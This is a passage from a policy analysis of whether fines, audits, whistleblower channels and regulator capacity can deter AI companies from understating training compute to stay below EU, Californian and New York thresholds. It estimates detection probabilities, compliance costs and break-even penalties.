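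Even with a perfect account of chip use, a company could label those 70,000 chip-days "exploratory research", which the European Commission does not count. The inspector would then have to judge whether the experiments contributed to the final model, because meters cannot measure that.

Erben and colleagues also describe chips that log their own activity for later inspection. They conclude that such a system could be highly effective, but that the technology is not yet available and would need cooperation between governments, chip makers, cloud companies and developers. A regulator investigating a model today has to rely on the upper rows of this table:

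| Evidence | What it can establish | Main weakness | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs and documentation | The total and how the company reached it | The developer produces them | In use; available by request or subpoena |
| Cloud billing records | Chip-hours, and so an upper limit | They don't show which work counts | Records exist, but no routine duty to share them |
| Energy records | Roughly how long the chips ran | They reveal little about utilisation | Partly available |
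| Outside estimates and test scores | Whether a low figure is plausible | Errors of a factor of 3 to 31 | In use by researchers |
| Access to the weights | The number of parameters | It doesn't reveal the number of tokens | The EU has the legal power |
| Power monitoring | Whether chips are training | It only weakly limits the amount | Experiments and simulations |
| Re-running and full accounting | Whether the declared work is accurate and complete | Needs wide access and agreed rules | Proposal |
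| Chips that log their own work | Potentially the whole total | The technology is missing | Proposal |

### Independent auditors

A regulator that can't check logs itself could require developers to hire auditors. New York's original RAISE Act required an independent audit every year, but the March 2026 amendments removed that requirement, as Cooley notes. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that the value of such audits depends on who chooses and pays the auditor.

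Factories in Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied 473 of these factories over two years. About half kept the existing system, in which each factory chose and paid its own auditor. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

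Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the particulate limit, while repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution.

Compute auditors would face the same temptation if developers hired them, and false compute figures are also likely to fall just below a threshold. Random assignment and central payment could work for AI too, although few firms have the expertise, and many of those would want other business from the same developers. Repeat measurements would be much harder because a training run can't be measured after it ends. An engineer can return to a chimney the following week, but a second compute auditor could check only the records that the first one saw.

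### Insiders

Employees know things that no outside test can reveal. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17% of them, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%.

An insider with documents makes several of the steps more likely to succeed. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an employee reports a false compute figure, and the regulator investigates 90% of such reports, finds proof in 80% of those cases and penalises 60% of the companies it has proof against. Insider reports then contribute 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 4.3% to p. An outside estimate might raise suspicion three times as often, but if it leads to an investigation only 40% of the time and to proof in only 25% of those cases, it contributes 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.6 = 1.8%.

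Detection depends heavily on how many people know about the misreporting. If each has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 5% with five people and 39% with 50. Hiding an entire training run would involve many engineers, but choosing a low utilisation figure might involve only a manager and a lawyer, because the engineers who supply the inputs might never see the final calculation.

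The EU launched a whistleblower channel for the AI Act in November 2025. Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and managers among those who can use it. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, they can report in any EU language, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox, all anonymously. The inbox is useful in compute cases because investigators will usually need to ask the whistleblower which logs to request. EU law has protected these whistleblowers against retaliation since 2 August 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025), though an engineer in San Francisco would probably have to rely mainly on American law.

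Two other European channels are less useful here. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* is open to the public but excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which contain most of the duties for general-purpose models. Companies that build products on another company's model can complain about breaches of those articles through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), but they must identify themselves, and they seldom know how much compute their supplier used. This channel does not cover the duty to notify, which is in Article 52, although a provider that hides a model above the threshold will normally breach Article 55 as well.

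California's SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against employees who disclose catastrophic risks or violations of the law, but it protects only staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher who learns that a model was trained with more than 10^26 operations would qualify, but an engineer who only operates the training cluster might not. The engineer could still use California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report suspected violations to the authorities. SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting process.

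New York's original RAISE Act protected employees, contractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns, but the March 2026 amendments deleted that section. The state's general labour law still protects workers who report what they reasonably believe to be illegal, so the deletion matters most to people who know of a danger but can't point to a broken law. It matters less to someone who knows that a developer has concealed a model, but it may still discourage them from reporting, since few engineers will know what the general law says.

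None of these AI laws offers informants money, although the evidence suggests that rewards increase reporting. In the United States, people who expose fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and usually keep 15% to 30% of what it recovers. Such fraud is common in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% in other industries. The gap is large, but it may not all be due to the money, because the industries differ in other ways.

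A reward would have to offset what an engineer risks by speaking out. A reward of 30% of California's maximum penalty of $1 million would be $300,000, less than many AI engineers earn in a year. The same share of a €300 million European fine would be €90 million. Larger rewards could attract reports about honest estimation errors, which the regulator would have to investigate before dismissing. An American informant may already qualify for a reward if the false figure also misled investors, because the Securities and Exchange Commission pays 10% to 30% of penalties above $1 million.

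### Whether regulators can follow up

Regulators need enough staff to investigate suspected misreporting. In mid-2026, the AI Office had more than 140 staff, with just over 40 of them working on AI safety. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reports that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies and that it may interview company employees during investigations. Interviews are useful in compute cases because two engineers may give different utilisation figures, which can reveal problems that a company's documents hide. The office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

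Christoph reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. Even if all 38 recruits do this work, they and the existing safety unit will total about 80 people, half the recommended minimum. Recruitment has been difficult. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that at least two of the office's staff had moved that year to Britain's AI Security Institute, which had started with £100 million, over twice the AI Office's budget of €46.5 million.

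If one compute investigation takes four people six months, the office could complete two a year with a permanent team of four, about a tenth of the safety unit. The office sent its first requests for information to more than 30 companies. If it picked two of 30 companies at random each year, each company would have about a 7% chance of being investigated that year.

The AI Office should do better than choosing at random. In a later Gujarat experiment, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo and colleagues doubled the inspection rate for some factories and chose the extra inspections at random. Compliance improved only slightly. They estimate that inspections the regulator chose itself reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. But targeting works only with good information, and the AI Office has no complete list of models near the threshold, whereas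 Gujarat's inspectors already had a list of factories.

The workload will also grow. Epoch AI projects that tens to hundreds of models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2030, and even more will exceed the EU's lower threshold. American states have even less capacity. New York's office has only just begun hiring, and California relies for enforcement on its Attorney General, who has many other laws to enforce.

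A regulator's capacity also affects whether it penalises misreporting. A regulator with few lawyers has a reason to accept a corrected figure rather than spend years in court, and the AI Office already prefers to start with technical discussions. The Commission's merger-control fines show that it does punish false information when the proof is clear. In a compute case, it would also have to show intention or negligence, and the company could cite a 30% margin of error in its defence.

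### Rough values for p

No regulator is known to have penalised anyone for a false compute figure, so p can't be measured. The values below are judgements based on the evidence above, and each could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

| Case | Suspicion | Investigation | Proof | Penalty | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: true total 1.2 × 10^25, low inputs chosen to stay below the threshold | 20% | 50% | 20% | 50% | 1% |
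| EU: true total 5 × 10^25, model not declared | 80% | 70% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| California: true total 1.2 × 10^26, no transparency report | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 1.2% |

The undeclared model at 5 × 10^25 is the easiest to catch, because outsiders can estimate that it is probably above the threshold and the company can't explain the gap as an estimation error. Proof is somewhat easier in California than in the first European case because the state doesn't have to prove fault, but the state is less likely to investigate without a filed figure to question.

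These values cover the whole period in which the regulator could still act. A developer that repeats the lie for each new model faces the risk again each time. If the chance of a penalty is 1% per model, the chance of at least one penalty after five models is 4.9%, while at 20% per model it is 67%. Repeated low figures would also make suspicion more likely.

An informant would change the first European case most. If an employee sent the AI Office messages in which managers discussed choosing low inputs, the Office would certainly suspect misreporting. With a 90% chance that it then investigates, a 70% chance that an investigation finds proof and a 60% chance that proof leads to a penalty, the overall probability of a penalty, p, would rise from 1% to 38%.

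## What a developer gains by underreporting

The gain from underreporting, g, is what a developer saves or earns by hiding that its model exceeds a threshold, compared with reporting the model truthfully. The break-even probability, p* = g/F, rises in proportion to it. The gain has four parts:

- the compliance work the developer avoids, such as evaluations, documentation and security;
- the income from releasing the model sooner;
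- the commercial value of facts it keeps secret;
- the time and risk it saves by avoiding further inquiries.

Published estimates cover only the compliance work. Of that work, only what the developer would not have done anyway counts towards g. A developer that would test its model for dangerous capabilities anyway saves nothing on those tests by hiding the model. In Europe, a provider that reports 0.97 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 1.2 × 10^25 still has the ordinary duties for general-purpose models, which include having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of its training data. The European Commission generally applies these duties to models that took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or generate images or video from text.

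### Estimates of compliance cost

The most detailed European estimate is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). The Future Society, a civil society group, wanted stricter rules, so a low figure helped its case. It costed the European Parliament's draft, the strictest version then under negotiation, because the final Act did not exist yet. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, it put the extra cost at about €980,000:

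- €483,000 for internal evaluation, which pays three operations and legal officers and two researchers for four months at San Francisco salaries;
- €138,000 for external evaluation, based on conversations with experts and on costs in other regulated industries;
- €360,000 for documentation and a quality management system, adapted from the Commission's own 2021 estimates for high-risk AI.

At 10^26 FLOP the total rises to about €1.4 million, partly because the group assumes that internal evaluation takes a third longer for every tenfold increase in compute.

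The Future Society estimates that compliance costs €980,000, or 0.42% of a €234 million investment that includes buying the chips. Compliance is a larger share of the cost of the training run alone. The European Commission estimates that a run at the threshold costs tens of millions of euros. If it costs €50 million, compliance adds about 2%. The Future Society's estimate assumes generous salaries but leaves out security, which the final Act requires. A company that already protects its model's weights well would spend little more on security, while one with weak security might spend more on it than on all other compliance combined.

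Estimates for the American rules rest on weaker methods. For *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), Rinehart asked several language models to read the RAISE Act and estimate the hours a frontier developer would need to comply. Rinehart's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025) applied the same method to the reporting rule the Commerce Department proposed in 2024. The table values each hour at $200, about what The Future Society's best-paid researcher would cost.

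| Rule | Source of estimate | Hours per company | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, June 2025 text | Rinehart | 1,070–2,810 in the first year, then 280–1,600 a year | $214,000–$562,000, then $56,000–$320,000 a year |
| Federal reporting rule | Bureau of Industry and Security | 333 a year if 15 companies report | $67,000 a year |
| Federal reporting rule | Rinehart | 280–1,140 in the first year | $56,000–$228,000 |
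| Federal reporting rule | Peko Wan, a technology executive | Not stated | $570,000–$815,500 a year |

Rinehart writes for the American Enterprise Institute and opposed the RAISE Act. He treats the wide range of answers as a sign that the law's cost is unpredictable, but the range could equally show that language models are poor at this task. He admits that his estimates for the federal rule are "heroic". The June 2025 bill required independent audits, which legislators have since removed, so the present law should cost less.

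The official figure for the federal rule is no more reliable. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected 5,000 hours a year in total from "between zero and 15" companies. That works out to about 333 hours each for 15 companies, or 1,000 each for five. An agency proposing a rule has a reason to present it as a light burden. Trade groups, which have the opposite interest, told the bureau that its figure was far too low. Wan's estimate is the highest, but Wan runs a cryptocurrency payments company, which is unlikely to train models of this size.

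The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection did not estimate developers' costs in its analysis of SB 53. Rinehart's figures for New York are the nearest guide, since the two states' laws are now almost the same. Those figures are probably too high for California, because it requires no audits and accepts a system card as the transparency report. Many developers already publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities and limits.

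### Delay, secrecy and inquiries

None of these laws requires a developer to wait for approval before releasing a model. In California, the developer can publish its transparency report on the day of release, and a European provider only has to notify the Commission. Reporting therefore delays a release only if the developer tests for longer than it otherwise would or the tests find something it must fix.

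A delay could still cost more than all the compliance work. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, puts the half-life of a lead on benchmarks (standard tests of ability) at six to 12 months. Suppose a lead is initially worth €500 million and its commercial value fades at the same rate. A month's delay then costs between €28 million and €55 million, at least 28 times The Future Society's estimate. If the tests reveal a danger that takes six months to fix, the loss is between €146 million and €250 million. If the chance of such a finding is 5%, a company that avoids the tests by underreporting saves an expected €7 million to €12 million. A company that would run the same tests and fix the problem anyway saves none of this by hiding its model.

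Anthropic told investors that added safety testing could affect its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Companies list almost every conceivable risk in IPO filings, so the warning shows that the effect is real but not how large it is.

Secrecy is a smaller benefit of underreporting. An industry submission to the AI Office, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, says that training compute "could be highly sensitive information". A rival that knew the figure could compare it with the model's performance, work out how efficient the developer's methods were, and decide whether to copy the approach or outspend it. But developers report the figure to regulators, so rivals would learn it only through a leak. A provider that worries about leaks also gains little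 from dropping below 10^25 FLOP, because its technical documentation must state its compute either way.

Reporting a model can also prompt more questions from regulators. Under the proposed federal rule, a company that notified the Bureau of Industry and Security would have had 30 days to answer detailed questions and seven days to answer each request for clarification. In Europe, OpenAI itself told the AI Office about the July Hugging Face incident, and the Commission then sent formal questions, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. Answering questions takes staff time, but the larger risk is that investigators find a different violation.

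Hiding a model gives only partial protection from inquiries. California sued OpenAI over the same incident under consumer and nuisance laws that have no compute threshold. Anthropic warns of "disproportionate regulatory action" in its IPO filing, but *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) links this risk to the company's views on AI safety, which a false compute figure would not conceal.

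### Which developers gain most

A company that already complies for other models saves little by hiding one more, because it has the evaluation team, quality management system and secure data centre in place. On The Future Society's figures, it would save at most the €621,000 cost of evaluating the extra model, and only the €138,000 for outside evaluators if it would do its own testing anyway. Honest reporting can be cheaper still for a variant of an existing model. The industry submission describes a draft of the EU's code of practice that, under certain conditions, let signatories skip repeated safety work on models derived from one they had already assessed.

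Complying with one law also makes it cheaper to comply with the next. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the American state laws and bills share core priorities with international rules. A developer that already evaluates its models to meet EU rules can reuse much of that work in California and New York.

By underreporting, a newcomer with a single model just above the threshold could avoid the whole cost of compliance. The law firm Quinn Emanuel argues that the AI Act significantly raises costs for models that pass a compute threshold but are much smaller than the best-known ones, making them less competitive. The firm gives no figure, and its clients include companies that would like lighter rules. Anthropic, which is large enough to bear the duties, also says they should apply only to established developers, to avoid burdening start-ups.

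But a newcomer often has a lawful alternative that limits the gain from lying. If it plans to use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, it can stop at the 10^25 threshold and have no obligations under the systemic-risk rules. Suppose that the last sixth of the compute would add €400,000 to the model's profits after covering its own cost, and that compliance would cost €980,000. The company's best honest choice is then to train less, and lying would gain it only €400,000 more. Once a company has trained past the threshold, it no longer has this option, and lying can save it the full €980,000. The industry submission warns that developers might also stay below the threshold by skipping minor safety modifications, which would be lawful but undesirable.

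A company that publishes impressive test results gains less from underreporting its training compute, because the Commission can still designate its model based on capabilities. The duties would then start later than if the company had reported accurately.

In California, nearly every developer gains little from avoiding paperwork. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) cites an Epoch AI projection of about ten models above 10^26 operations by 2026, and the companies that can afford such models will often have several of them. A smaller frontier developer avoids only a one-page report and the duty to report serious incidents.

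The values below are illustrations built from these figures. They leave out security, secrecy and inquiries, for which there are no usable estimates.

| Developer | What it avoids | Rough gain |
|---|---|---|
| EU: established, hides one more model | Some or all of the evaluation | €0.1–0.6 million |
| EU: newcomer, one model, no delay | All the estimated work | €1 million |
| EU: newcomer, a month's delay to a lead worth €50 million | The work and the delay | €4–6 million |
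| EU: any developer, six months' delay to a lead worth €500 million | Fixing a danger that tests would reveal | €150–250 million |
| California: large company, first frontier model, no delay | Framework and reports | $0.2–0.6 million |
| California: smaller frontier developer, no delay | A short report | Under $10,000 |

### Whether leading developers gain almost nothing

The largest developers seem to have little reason to lie about compute. The argument for this has three premises:

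1. The duties are cheap compared with the cost of training.
2. Leading developers already do most of the required work.
3. Scale attracts customers and investors, so a developer wants to be known for it.

There is strong evidence that the compliance work itself is cheap. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing as showing about $131 billion on hand and roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power. A cost of €1.4 million per model is negligible beside either. But a rich company may still prefer to keep €1.4 million if it thinks it won't be caught. Deterring it requires an expected penalty much larger than the gain, however small the gain is as a share of the training budget.

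Some people in the industry also act as if these laws cost far more than the paperwork. AllMind's *Here's what's in the RAISE Act*, a news summary, reports that a political fund of more than $100 million, backed by OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others, planned to spend millions against the Act's sponsor. That is several times Rinehart's estimate of one company's first-year cost. The comparison is loose because the original bill would also have barred models that posed an unreasonable risk, and because a campaign against one legislator may discourage others from proposing stricter laws.

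Anthropic says that SB 53's requirements "would formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already follow. In its letter to the legislature, it named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as taking similar approaches. Anthropic has an interest in saying this, because a company that already pays for safety work benefits when the law makes its rivals pay too. But leading developers do publish safety frameworks and system cards, which anyone can check.

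Developers' voluntary practice is less complete on incidents, many of which OpenAI described to Californian investigators but not to the public. Developers can also stop voluntary work, as Anthropic warned when it supported SB 53. A company that wants to cut its safety work gains by hiding a model, because it avoids the legal duty to continue that work.

The premise about scale is the weakest. Developers advertise their data centres and chip orders, but they often don't disclose how much compute they used for a particular model, so Epoch AI has to estimate it. A company can therefore promote its total capacity to investors while giving a regulator a low figure for one model. Customers have little reason to care about the figure either. PitchBook attributes Anthropic's commercial strength to how deeply customers have built its coding tool into their work, not to its benchmark results. A low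 figure may even attract investors. DeepSeek drew attention partly because it had reportedly built a strong model with limited compute.

The argument therefore supports only the claim that a leading developer gains very little by hiding a model if it tests its models thoroughly and is willing to act on the results. A leading developer could gain a great deal if it is in a close race and expects the tests to find a problem, or if it has begun to cut its safety work.

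### How long the gain lasts

A developer that the regulator catches must still comply, so part of the gain is only a delay in spending. Suppose a developer avoids €980,000 of work, is caught after two years and then has to do it all. If it can earn 10% a year on its money, the delay has saved it about €170,000.

Postponing the work may save more than that because compliance is likely to become cheaper. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) predict that AI systems will take over many compliance tasks, including safety evaluations, transparency reports and letters to regulators. They expect physical work, such as guarding a data centre, to remain. O'Keefe and Frazier place themselves on opposite sides of the debate over AI regulation, which makes their prediction harder to dismiss as advocacy. If automation halves the cost within two years, the provider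 in the example saves about €575,000 by postponing the work. But doing it late could cost more, since engineers may have to reconstruct old records or rebuild security around a model already in use.

Other parts of the gain are permanent. A developer that has skipped two years of monitoring cannot do it afterwards, and the regulator may see little point in fully evaluating a model that has already been withdrawn. The developer also keeps the income from an early release unless a court takes it away. If the value of a lead halves every six months, only one-sixteenth of it remains after two years, so by the time the regulator acts, the developer has already collected most of what the head start was worth.

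The break-even probability p* therefore depends on which part of the gain is largest. If a company mainly saves on paperwork, it loses most of its gain when caught, and p* is close to g/(g + F). If it mainly gains from an earlier release, it keeps nearly all of that gain even when caught, and p* is close to g/F.

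## Whether expected sanctions exceed the gains

A fine deters a risk-neutral developer only if the probability of paying it exceeds the break-even probability, p* = g/F, where g is the gain from misreporting and F is the fine. The table gives p* under current laws for three assumed gains, in euros or dollars. A gain of 1 million is close to the estimated cost of compliance work for a European newcomer. The other two gains are based on a developer whose lead is worth 500 million, which would lose roughly 15 million from a delay of one to two weeks and roughly 150 million from spending six months fixing a danger. The fines are legal maximums except in the second row, and p* is calculated as if the developer keeps its gain when caught.

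| Law and developer | Fine (F) | p* if g is 1 million | p* if g is 15 million | p* if g is 150 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: turnover of €10 billion | €300 million | 0.3% | 5% | 50% |
| EU: same provider, fine at a tenth of the ceiling (assumed) | €30 million | 3.3% | 50% | 500% |
| EU: turnover below €500 million | €15 million | 6.7% | 100% | 1,000% |
| California: one violation | $1 million | 100% | 1,500% | 15,000% |
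| California: four violations (assumed) | $4 million | 25% | 375% | 3,750% |
| New York: one first and four subsequent violations (assumed) | $13 million | 7.7% | 115% | 1,154% |
| Federal: false statement, gain not proved | $500,000 | 200% | 3,000% | 30,000% |
| Federal: Defense Production Act, gain not proved | $200,000 | 500% | 7,500% | 75,000% |
| Federal: either offence, gain proved | Twice the gain | 50% | 50% | 50% |

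Where p* is above 100%, the developer profits even if it is certain to pay the penalty. The penalty for one California violation therefore cannot offset a gain of $15 million. If the developer also loses its gain when caught, p* for a gain of 15 million falls to 4.8% for the large European provider, 50% for the small one and 94% for one California violation.

The actual probability of a penalty is probably far below most of these values. The rough estimates so far were 1% for a European provider just above the threshold, 20% for one at five times the threshold, and 1.2% for a Californian developer just above its own threshold. For a European provider with a turnover of €10 billion facing the maximum fine, the expected penalty is €3 million just above the threshold and €60 million at five times the threshold. If hiding a model gained the provider €15 million, it would hide the first model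 but not the second. If the fine were a tenth of the maximum, the expected penalties would be €0.3 million and €6 million, and the provider would hide both.

The number of violations matters most in the American states. At $1 million each, California would need 16 violations for expected penalties to exceed $15 million if detection were certain, and more than 1,250 if its probability were 1.2%. New York would need fewer. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists a missing disclosure statement among the violations that the Attorney General can penalise. A developer that wrongly classified three models could therefore be missing five documents (a framework, three transparency reports and the disclosure statement). If each one after the first counts as a subsequent violation, the maximum penalty is $13 million. Under the Act's original maximums of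 $10 million and $30 million, it would be $130 million, and p* would be 12% instead of 115%.

### How growth changes a turnover-based ceiling

The European ceiling is 3% of turnover "in the preceding financial year". Neither Article 101 nor the Commission's implementing regulation specifies whether this means the year before the misreporting or the year before the fine. For a developer whose revenue is growing several-fold a year, the choice of year can change the ceiling by a factor of ten.

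Competition law, which has a similarly worded ceiling of 10%, suggests using turnover from the year before the fine. In a cartel case against the zip maker YKK, the Court of Justice reduced the fine on one subsidiary to €2.79 million. According to the National Law Review, that was 10% of the subsidiary's turnover in 2006, the year before the Commission imposed the fine, less a discount for leniency. The glassmaker Pilkington later challenged the exchange rate that the Commission applied to its turnover in pounds. A different rate could have saved it almost €40 million, but the Court rejected the challenge. According to the Kluwer Competition Law Blog (2016), the Commission's practice is to use the average rate for the last full business year before its decision. The choice of exchange rate could also affect fines on American developers, which earn mostly dollars.

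British law avoids the ambiguity. *The Competition Act 1998 (Determination of Turnover for Penalties) Order 2000* (2000) specifies the business year before the decision or, if figures for that year are not yet available, the one before that. The AI Act has no such fallback. A court would probably follow the competition cases and use the year before the decision, but a provider fined in January, before its accounts are ready, could dispute which year is the last complete one.

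Anthropic's published revenue illustrates how much is at stake. (Nothing suggests that the company has misreported its compute.) According to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, Anthropic's securities filing shows revenue of $4.585 billion in 2025 and $33.242 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the total for 2026 will be about $50.2 billion. Suppose a company with these revenues gave a false compute figure in November 2026 and the Commission fined it in late 2027:

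- Counting from the false figure, the relevant year is 2025 and the ceiling is about $138 million. For a gain of $15 million, p* is 11%.
- Counting from the fine, the relevant year is 2026 and the ceiling is about $1.5 billion. For the same gain, p* is 1%.

Growth can also reverse the usual effect of delay. A penalty years away normally deters less, because money paid later costs less today. But if turnover is T when the company lies and grows by a fraction k each year, the ceiling after n years is

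0.03 · T · (1 + k)^n

If a provider has a turnover of €1 billion that doubles each year, its maximum penalty rises from €30 million to €240 million in three years. Discounted at 10% a year, the later maximum is worth €180 million at the time of the lie, six times the initial one, so slow enforcement raises the maximum penalty for this company.

A ceiling that rises with turnover permits a higher fine but does not require one, and the Commission has to consider the gravity and duration of the infringement, neither of which depends on how much the provider has grown. The prospect of a higher ceiling also matters only to a start-up that expects to grow. One that is close to bankruptcy and lies to release a model quickly may have no turnover by the time of the decision. Its ceiling would still be at least €15 million, but it might be unable to pay that much.

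Growth through a takeover may not raise the ceiling on fines for earlier conduct. In the YKK case, the Court based the ceiling for a subsidiary's conduct before its takeover on the subsidiary's own turnover, not the whole group's. If the same rule applies under the AI Act, a technology group's purchase of a start-up with €50 million in turnover would not raise the ceiling for a false figure the start-up gave before the sale.

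In California and New York, a developer becomes subject to the penalty clause once its revenue passes $500 million, but the maximum penalty then stays the same, so it becomes a smaller share of revenue as the developer grows. Anthropic's revenue was $16.956 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so $1 million was about eight minutes' revenue.

### Costs beyond the fine

A provider that gets caught may lose more than the fine. Suppose a provider with a turnover of €10 billion could gain €15 million by hiding a model, and expects a fine of €30 million if it is penalised. If the chance of a penalty is 20%, the expected fine is €6 million, which is €9 million less than the gain. The provider's other losses from being penalised would have to reach €45 million to make up the difference. If the chance is only 1%, they would have to reach about €1.5 billion.

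**Withdrawal from the market.** If the provider earns €2 billion a year from the model in Europe and keeps 30% of that as profit, a three-month withdrawal would cost it €150 million. To add €9 million to the expected penalty, the Commission would have to order a withdrawal in about 30% of the cases it penalises. That is very unlikely for a false compute figure, given that the Commission's spokesman reserved such measures for "extreme cases". Closer scrutiny of the provider's next model is more plausible and could delay that launch by weeks.

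The AI Act's fines for general-purpose models fall on providers, and California's and New York's penalties fall on large frontier developers. An individual risks prison mainly by lying to the US federal government. No federal agency currently requires regular compute reports, so an executive can usually avoid this risk by saying nothing, though a new mandatory survey would quickly remove that option.

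**Investor lawsuits.** If exposure of misreporting reduced the value of a €100 billion listed company by 1%, its shareholders would lose €1 billion. Investors who sue typically recover only a small part of such a loss. At an assumed 4%, the company would pay €40 million, close to the €45 million needed. But investors would first have to show that the company misled *them*, which would be difficult if it had never told the market anything about its compute or legal status.

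A provider that misreports can lose customers, who don't have to prove anything in court before leaving. Losing 1.5% of its sales at a 30% profit margin would cost the provider €45 million a year, which is enough to change its decision about misreporting when the chance of a penalty is 20%. EU procurement rules also let public buyers exclude a bidder for grave professional misconduct, and American agencies can bar a contractor for false statements.

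This last group is the most likely to matter, because it follows almost automatically once the public learns of the lie, even if the regulator imposes no fine. The public might learn of it from a whistleblower who speaks to a newspaper, for example. Few customers care how many operations went into training a chatbot, but a bank or hospital that relies on a developer's safety claims may care a lot that the developer lied to the regulator.

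Article 101 does not expressly require the Commission to publish its fines, only to tell the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, about them "as appropriate". The implementing regulation lets the Commission ask companies to mark the business secrets in its decisions, which suggests that it plans to publish the decisions. New York has a small advantage because the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* requires the state's new office to publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements. Customers and rivals will be able to see which well-known companies are missing. But the list covers companies, not models, so it won't expose a listed company that hides one of its models.

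None of these losses comes near €1.5 billion unless the scandal threatens the whole business. They can therefore deter a provider from hiding a model far above the threshold, but they hardly affect a provider that slightly lowers its compute estimate to stay just under the threshold.

### Whether the present sanctions suffice

The case for the present system starts with the companies that train most of the largest models. An established European provider with a turnover of €10 billion saves at most about €0.6 million in compliance work by hiding one more model. At the maximum fine, p* is 0.2%, so a 1% chance of paying makes the expected fine at least five times the saving. The most powerful models are also well above the threshold, where detection is more likely, and the maximum fine rises as a company's turnover grows.

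The European fine also gives the American laws some indirect support. A model above California's threshold of 10^26 operations exceeds the European threshold at least tenfold, so a developer that sells it in Europe must notify the Commission and state its compute. If the developer then hides the model from California, its European notification contradicts what it told the state. It could also lie to the Commission, but with a 20% chance of a €300 million fine, the expected penalty for that lie is €60 million. The Commission must keep the notification confidential, so California may never see it. Even so, giving regulators contradictory accounts is risky for a company if its employees can compare them.

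A critic would reply that few fines reach the maximum. In the merger cases, Facebook paid 22% of its estimated maximum and General Electric paid 5%. If fines are set at a tenth of the maximum, a provider just above the threshold expects to pay €0.3 million, half of the €0.6 million it might save. A newcomer saves about €1 million and expects to pay €0.15 million even if fines are set at the maximum. In California, a large company that hides its first frontier model saves $0.2 million to $0.6 million. It expects to pay $24,000 if it is missing a framework and one report. The New York Law Journal (2025) calls the stakes in New York "modest". Smaller frontier developers face no penalty under either state's law.

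The critic's most important example is a developer in a close race that expects safety tests to find a problem. If fixing the problem would take six months and cost €150 million, p* is 50% for a fine at the €300 million ceiling. With a €30 million fine, even certain punishment would not deter misreporting, because the fine is smaller than the cost avoided.

For large European providers, the disagreement comes mainly from different assumptions about whether the duties only require paperwork or also affect when a developer releases its model. If they only require paperwork and cost €0.6 million, a detection probability between 0.2% and 2%, depending on the size of the fine, is enough for the expected fine to exceed the gain from misreporting. The Commission could plausibly achieve that with better targeting and a few more investigators. If they also affect release timing and cost €150 million,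 no realistic improvement in detection would be enough.

The second possibility deserves more weight than its frequency suggests, because lawmakers imposed the testing duties for models in which tests would find something, and hiding is most profitable for those models. A developer that knows nothing yet about its model's dangers falls between the two cases. In the earlier example of a 5% chance of such a finding, it expects to save €7 million to €12 million by avoiding the tests. At the maximum fine, this puts p* at 2% to 4%, which is above the estimated probability for a model just over the threshold but well below the estimate for a model far over it.

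At a 1.2% probability, the state laws' $1 million maximum penalty is too low to deter misreporting, even if the developer only wants to avoid paperwork. Deterrence in those states therefore has to come from publicity, older consumer laws and the developer's other reasons to be honest.

### Fines scaled to training cost

To deter misreporting, a fine must be at least the gain divided by the probability of being fined (g/p). At California's estimated probability of 1.2%, deterring a gain of $0.4 million takes a fine of $33 million, and deterring a gain of $15 million takes $1.25 billion. Fines could reach larger amounts if they were tied to what the developer spent on training.

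*SB 1047*, which California's legislature passed in 2024, would have allowed a civil penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for any later one. But these penalties would have applied only to violations that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that posed "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". A developer that only hid a model's size would not have faced them, although a court could still have ordered it to comply.

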